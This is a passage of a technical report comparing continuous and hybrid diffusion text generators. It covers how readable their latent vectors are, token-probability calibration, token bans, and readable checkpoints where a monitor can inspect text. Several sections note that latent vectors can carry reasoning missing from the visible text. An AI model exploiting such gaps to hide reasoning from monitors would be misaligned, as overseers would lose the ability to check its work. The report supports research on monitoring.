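These are small models with a handful of latent steps, and their developers trained them on written solutions, which may be why the vectors resemble written reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the same tools may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Longer problems may also be harder to monitor. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses the logit lens to check whether CODI's vectors contain the right intermediate values. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary,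 the vectors contained these values only in problems with fewer than three steps.

Developers have little commercial reason so far to accept the loss of readability. On the arithmetic problems, the Llama model solved 59.4% with written reasoning, 56.0% with CODI and 35.7% with Coconut. Latent reasoning needed fewer tokens, which might matter more for models that write thousands of them.

### How far the reassurance extends to continuous generators

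A rough way to compare the designs is to count how many times the main network can run before its results have to pass through readable tokens:

| Model | Network passes between readable tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregressive model | 1 |
| CALM | 1 for every four tokens |
| Coconut and CODI, with six latent vectors | 6 |
| DiffusionGemma | 1 if its vectors are readable, otherwise up to 48 |
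| Nemotron-Labs-Sigma | 8 if distilled, otherwise up to 256 for every 32 tokens |
| ELF | 32 to 64 in most tests, 1,024 for mathematics |

By this measure, CALM is much closer to an ordinary model than its continuous output suggests. It reads back only the tokens it generates, so any other information in a vector is lost and a long calculation still has to pass through text. Sheffield and colleagues consider it acceptable to generate even a whole sentence at a time. If CALM read back its vectors instead, its depth would grow with the length of the text.

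LangFlow, Plaid and Sigma keep noisy vectors from step to step, but researchers could test them in much the same way as DiffusionGemma. With a simple deterministic sampler, the current vector is a weighted sum of the starting noise and all the predictions so far. After two of four equal steps, for example, it is one half noise, one sixth the first prediction and one third the second. Each prediction is an average of token embeddings. If researchers restricted every prediction to a few likely tokens, the network could pass on only those tokens and their weights. Good performance under this restriction would suggest that the noisy vectors contain little hidden information.

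Nobody seems to have run this test, and its outcome is hard to predict. DiffusionGemma can rely on a canvas of definite tokens when its vectors lose information, but these models have no such canvas. In Sigma, many different distributions also produce the same 16 numbers, so the network might not respond to a restricted distribution as we would expect from the tokens in it.

ELF doesn't allow the same restriction, because its denoiser computes no token probabilities. Decoding its early vectors doesn't produce a short list either, since at the first step in Du and Ma's recordings, the readout was on average as uncertain as an even choice among about 480 tokens. Even if the decoded tokens were readable, the vector could contain other information. To test whether that information matters, a researcher could decode the prediction into tokens, encode those tokens again, and continue the run from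 the new vectors. If ELF still produced equally good text, the discarded information would not have mattered.

ELF's vectors may be more readable than those of Coconut or CODI because training pushes ELF's prediction towards the encoding of a real text at every noise level. Coconut's and CODI's hidden states have to help produce the right answer, but nothing ties each one directly to a piece of text. Training ELF on rewards for its final answers could weaken the link between its vectors and text, since the intermediate vectors would then also have to be useful for later steps.

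For now, the question matters little in practice for ELF, a small research model that doesn't carry out long tasks. No published study seems to have tested whether the intermediate states of ELF or CALM contain reasoning that is missing from their text.

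## What do designs that combine vectors and tokens give back?

Several designs use both vectors and tokens during generation, which restores some of the access that purely continuous models lack. Most of them compute token probabilities as they generate. How informative these probabilities are depends on how far the vectors had already determined the word when the model computed them. Only Sigma's attached next-token stream provides ordinary next-token probabilities, and these describe the stream's own predictions, which can differ from those of the diffusion process.

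### Drawing tokens while the vectors are noisy

CANDI, the hybrid model from Pynadath and colleagues, starts with noise at every position. At each step, the program picks some of the noisy positions at random, draws a token for each from the network's softmax, and keeps those tokens for the rest of the run. The vectors at the other positions move a little towards the network's prediction. With ten equal steps, about 10% of all positions get their token at each step. The finished tokens give the network clear context for the positions that are still noisy, such as the word "New" beside one of them.

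When a design draws the token from the softmax distribution, the softmax probability predicts how often each token is chosen. In the earlier one-word example, a deterministic run that reached a probability of 0.43 for token A always ended in B, whereas drawing the token at that point gives A 43% of the time.

The recorded probability still depends on when the token is drawn. In that run, A's probability fell from 0.70 at the first step to 0.002 near the end. A recorded probability of 0.99 can therefore mean that the model strongly prefers a word or that the noisy vector already nearly determines it. Pynadath and colleagues measure noise by the share of wrong tokens that outrank the right one in the noisy vector, and they lower this share steadily during generation. Their formula implies that at a share of 40%, the vector typically multiplies the right token's odds against any one rival by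 only 1.1. At 10% the factor is about 27, and at 1% it is about 50,000. The earliest draws therefore come closest to the model's own preference, although the model has few finished words to use as context at that point.

A token banned at the sampling step can't be drawn, and later steps can adapt to its replacement. CANDI can also use a classifier trained only on clean data to guide generation. It rounds each noisy vector to its top token, computes the classifier's gradient at those tokens, and adds the gradient to the vectors' update. Pynadath and colleagues tested this on small molecules, with drug-likeness and the number of rings as targets. CANDI did better than a guided masked model and about as well as a guided model that uses random tokens, both of which needed classifiers trained on corrupted inputs.

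CCDD, from Zhou and colleagues, keeps two versions of the whole text throughout, one made of partly masked tokens and one made of noisy vectors from a pretrained text encoder. One network reads both versions at every step and predicts both, and the program updates each by its own rule. The token probabilities therefore depend on the vectors as well as the visible tokens. (DiffusionGemma also passes both tokens and vectors from step to step.)

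In CCDD, Zhou and colleagues remove the vectors at random during training, so the network learns to predict tokens with and without them. They use the difference between the two sets of logits for guidance, but a developer could also record both sets, which could show how much the vectors contribute. If "Paris" had a probability of 0.95 with the vectors and 0.40 without them, most of the model's confidence would have come from the vectors. Nobody seems to have tested this as a confidence measure.

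CCDD probably does some of its reasoning in its vectors too. Zhou and colleagues trained versions with 6 million parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. CCDD solved 67.8% of the puzzles in two steps, while a masked model of the same size solved 52.0% in 20 steps. Someone who reads only CCDD's tokens might therefore miss part of the calculation.

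### Generating the vectors first

Perplexity is a poor way to compare such hybrids with other models. Zhou and colleagues report a perplexity of at most 29.2 for CCDD on news sentences, against 39.2 for a masked model with the same number of parameters. Pynadath and colleagues object that counting only the tokens favours a hybrid, because its vectors already contain information about the text. Counting the vectors too would mean comparing likelihoods over different kinds of data.

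*DiLaDiff* (Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues, 2026) separates the two stages completely. A continuous diffusion model first generates 512 vectors that summarise a text of 1,024 tokens. A masked diffusion model, the decoder, then fills in the tokens over many steps, using the finished vectors at every step. When the vectors are computed from real text, the decoder's perplexity on that text is at most 3.25, compared with at most 30.0 for a masked model without vectors.

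On a logarithmic scale, the vectors remove about 65% of the uncertainty about the wording and leave the rest to the decoder. The split is rough because both perplexities are upper limits. DiLaDiff's token probabilities, like those of CoDAR's contextual decoder, cover only the uncertainty left to the decoder. When Lemercier and colleagues decoded the same vectors ten times, the results differed somewhat but were much closer in meaning to each other than to texts decoded from other vectors. The probabilities can therefore show how much the wording could have varied, but they are little help in judging whether another run would have produced a different claim.

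The same limit applies to control. A program can ban "Paris" at every decoding step, and the decoder can adjust the surrounding words. But the vectors are final by then, so if they describe Paris, the decoder will probably refer to it in another way.

The decoder's confidence is still good enough to guide the order in which it writes. Large masked models often start with the positions where their confidence is highest. Lemercier and colleagues tried this on models about the size of GPT-2 Small. The masked model without vectors kept choosing tokens with very high confidence, such as "the" and full stops, and its text was unusable. The same method produced reasonable text with vectors, but the entropy of the text fell from about 5.40 to 5.00 (real text has 5.44) and the MAUVE score dropped considerably.

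Lemercier and colleagues caution that the baseline's failure may not occur in larger models, since confidence is a reliable guide in large discrete models such as LLaDA. Their test also concerns which position to fill next, so it doesn't show whether confident statements are more often true.

With 64 decoding steps, the model with vectors scored better on both generative perplexity and MAUVE than the masked baseline did with 1,024, and it ran seven times as fast. Generating the vectors in 200 steps more than doubled the decoding time at 64 steps. A distilled version generated them in five steps, which added only 5% to the decoding time but slightly reduced quality.

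### Committing tokens one by one

*Projected Autoregression* (Naparstek, 2026) returns to writing from left to right, but the network predicts a vector for each token. After the text, the program keeps a short "liquid tail" of unfinished vectors that start as random noise. At every step, it moves each vector part of the way towards the network's latest prediction. For example, if each step covers half the remaining distance and the prediction stays at 1, a value of 0 becomes 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. After moving the vectors, the program replaces the front one with the embedding of the nearest token and adds a new random vector at the back.

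This design produces distances to tokens but no token probabilities. The nearest-token rule is deterministic, so with a fixed prompt and settings, outputs vary only because the starting vectors are random. Naparstek ran each of ten prompts five times with a tail of 16 vectors. On average, two outputs for the same prompt shared only about a fifth of their combined vocabulary. A vector that ends up very close to "Canberra" therefore doesn't show that the model would choose "Canberra" on another run.

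Developers regain the ability to ban a token outright, because the program can skip a forbidden token when it looks for the token nearest to a vector, and the network reads the replacement at the next step. If the tail holds only one unfinished vector, each prediction depends only on finished tokens and fresh noise. In a longer tail, some unfinished vectors remain after each token is committed, and they can carry information to later predictions without it appearing in the readable text.

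One drawback is lower text quality. Naparstek adapted a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on 50 prompts. The model hardly ever repeated itself, but its MAUVE score was 0.849, compared with 0.946 for an ordinary model with top-p sampling, and its answers were less relevant to the prompts. When asked to continue a sentence about humanity's remarkable achievement in the summer of 1969, it wrote about the discovery of bacteria. A tail of 16 also multiplies the work per token by up to 16, although a tail of one adds no work and already produces most of the change in style.

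### Checkpoints every few tokens

CALM and Sigma return to tokens less often, every 4 tokens in CALM and every 32 in Sigma, but neither carries its vectors past that point. Feeding CALM's vectors back into the transformer hurt performance, and Shao and colleagues think this was because such compact inputs were hard for the transformer to unpack. CALM instead feeds back the embeddings of the four decoded tokens after passing them through a small network. In Sigma, later blocks receive only the finished tokens, embedded with a separate table, so any other information in the 16-number vectors is lost.

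In a 256-token answer, CALM therefore has 64 readable checkpoints and Sigma has 8. At each one, a program can search the new text for forbidden words or send it to a monitor. If either check finds a problem, the program can discard the last group of tokens and regenerate it before the model builds on it, which takes much less compute than regenerating the whole answer.

Checkpoints do not show how confident the model was, because the probabilities at the readout still describe finished vectors. More frequent checkpoints would also slow generation. The distilled Sigma can produce 32 tokens in 8 passes, or 4 tokens per pass. If each block had 16 tokens and still took 8 passes, it would produce only 2 tokens per pass.

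### Scoring a finished block

Sigma's next-token stream can score a finished block in a single pass, as an ordinary autoregressive model scores any text. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the diffusion process has written "Sydney, on the coast":

| | Sydney | , | on | the | coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final softmax of the diffusion process | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
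| Next-token stream | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The stream's probabilities multiply to 0.0038, a negative log-probability of 5.57. The low score for "Sydney" would be a useful warning that the final softmax doesn't provide. The score of 0.20 for "on" is harmless, since many other phrases could follow the comma. As in any autoregressive model, the score for "coast" is calculated as if the preceding words were right.

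The 0.10 is the stream's probability for "Sydney", which can differ from the generator's. If the diffusion process produced "Sydney" in 30 out of 100 runs, the generator's probability would be about 0.30. Guidance can widen such differences because it changes the generator's outputs but not the stream's predictions.

Benchmarks confirm that the two can disagree. Yang and colleagues tested both ways of generating text with the 8-billion-parameter model before instruction tuning:

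| Benchmark | Next-token stream | Diffusion, 256 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.8% | 88.6% |
| HumanEval (Python) | 56.1% | 65.1% |
| MBPP (Python) | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| Average of six benchmarks | 67.5% | 71.2% |

The stream is weaker than the diffusion process here, so it may give low scores to some correct programs that only the diffusion process can write. After instruction tuning, their averages over ten benchmarks were almost equal, at 58.7% and 59.1%, but the two may still give different answers.

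Scoring takes at most one extra pass per block. Sigma already runs each finished block through the network during the next block's first denoising step, so a program could probably collect most of the scores with almost no extra computation. There seem to be no published tests of whether these scores detect Sigma's errors. GPT-2's perplexity was almost useless for detecting bad answers from discrete diffusion models, but that result may not apply to Sigma, whose stream is a much stronger model and shares most of its weights with the generator.

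A masked model adapted to vectors offers another way to score finished text. *DSL-LLaDA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA-8B for another 1,000 steps on noisy vectors instead of masks. The resulting model can generate text by continuous denoising, producing a vocabulary distribution at every step and choosing final tokens only at the end. On four summarisation benchmarks, it beat the discrete versions of LLaDA when they had at most 16 passes. It can also still fill in masks, so a developer could mask a word in the finished text and read its probability given the words on both sides.

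Those probabilities are well calibrated, at least on ordinary text. With 30% of the tokens masked, the expected calibration error was 0.026, compared with 0.039 for the original LLaDA, and accuracy rose from 65.1% to 67.0%. This test measures how well the model predicts missing tokens, so it doesn't show whether its answers to questions are calibrated. The method also requires the word to be masked. When Yu and colleagues left wrong words in place, the model corrected many random tokens but tended to keep words that were wrong in meaning or fact.

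### Speculative decoding

Sigma can also use diffusion only to speed up next-token generation. It does this through speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and a second model checks them together. Sigma's denoiser drafts 32 tokens in a single pass from pure noise. The next-token stream then checks the draft in one pass, keeps the tokens before the first one that differs from its own top choice, and adds one token of its own. If the draft is "tea with milk" and the stream would have generated "tea with lemon", Sigma keeps "tea with" and adds "lemon". If it keeps nine tokens, two passes produce ten tokens instead of two.

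The output is exactly the text the stream would have written alone by always taking its most likely token, so the stream's probabilities apply directly to it. Ordinary logit edits also work. If a developer bans a token, the stream uses its most likely allowed token and rejects any draft that doesn't match, which only slows generation. The usual problems with token probabilities remain, including overconfidence after post-training.

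Yang and colleagues measured speed on one NVIDIA GB200 processor, handling one request at a time. Speculative decoding was up to 3.18 times as fast as the same model's next-token generation with 3 billion parameters, and up to 4.20 times as fast with 8 billion. The larger model's average speedup was 3.46 times, compared with 3.04 for the matched discrete model. These figures come from distilled versions with extra training to make the stream accept more of each draft.

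Accuracy stays at the level of the next-token stream, so users lose any accuracy advantage of full diffusion. In the benchmark results above, that advantage was 3.7 percentage points on average and 9 points on HumanEval.

### How the designs compare

In the table, a hard ban is one that guarantees a token's absence.

| Design | Token probability | What it depends on | Hard token ban | Readable checkpoints | Extra cost |
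|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANDI | At each draw | Finished tokens and noisy vectors | At the draw; later steps can adapt | Finished tokens at every step, but vectors persist | Little, with an approximate sampler |
| CCDD | At every step | Partly masked tokens and noisy vectors | At the draw; later steps can adapt | Finished tokens at every step, but vectors persist | From no extra parameters to more than twice as many |
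| DiLaDiff | At every decoding step | Partly masked tokens and finished vectors | During decoding, but the vectors can't change | Only once the vectors are finished | 5% more time with 5 vector steps and 64 decoding steps |
| DSL-LLaDA | At every step, or by masking finished words | Noisy vectors, or the surrounding text | At the readout; bans at earlier steps let the text adapt | None before the end | 1,000 training steps, plus a pass for each set of masked words |
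| Projected Autoregression | None, only distances | Not applicable | At each commitment | Every token, but complete only with a tail of one | Up to K times the work for a tail of K vectors |
| CALM | At the readout | The finished vector | At the readout; the next group can adapt | Every 4 tokens | None, but estimating the model's own probabilities takes repeated draws |
| Sigma, diffusion only | At every step | Noisy vectors and earlier blocks | At the readout; bans at earlier steps let the block adapt | Every 32 tokens | None |
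| Sigma, with scoring | For every finished token, from the next-token stream | The preceding tokens | As with diffusion only | Every 32 tokens | At most one pass per block |
| Sigma, speculative decoding | For every token, from the next-token stream | The preceding tokens | At every token; later text adapts | After every two passes | None in time, but any accuracy gain from full diffusion is lost |
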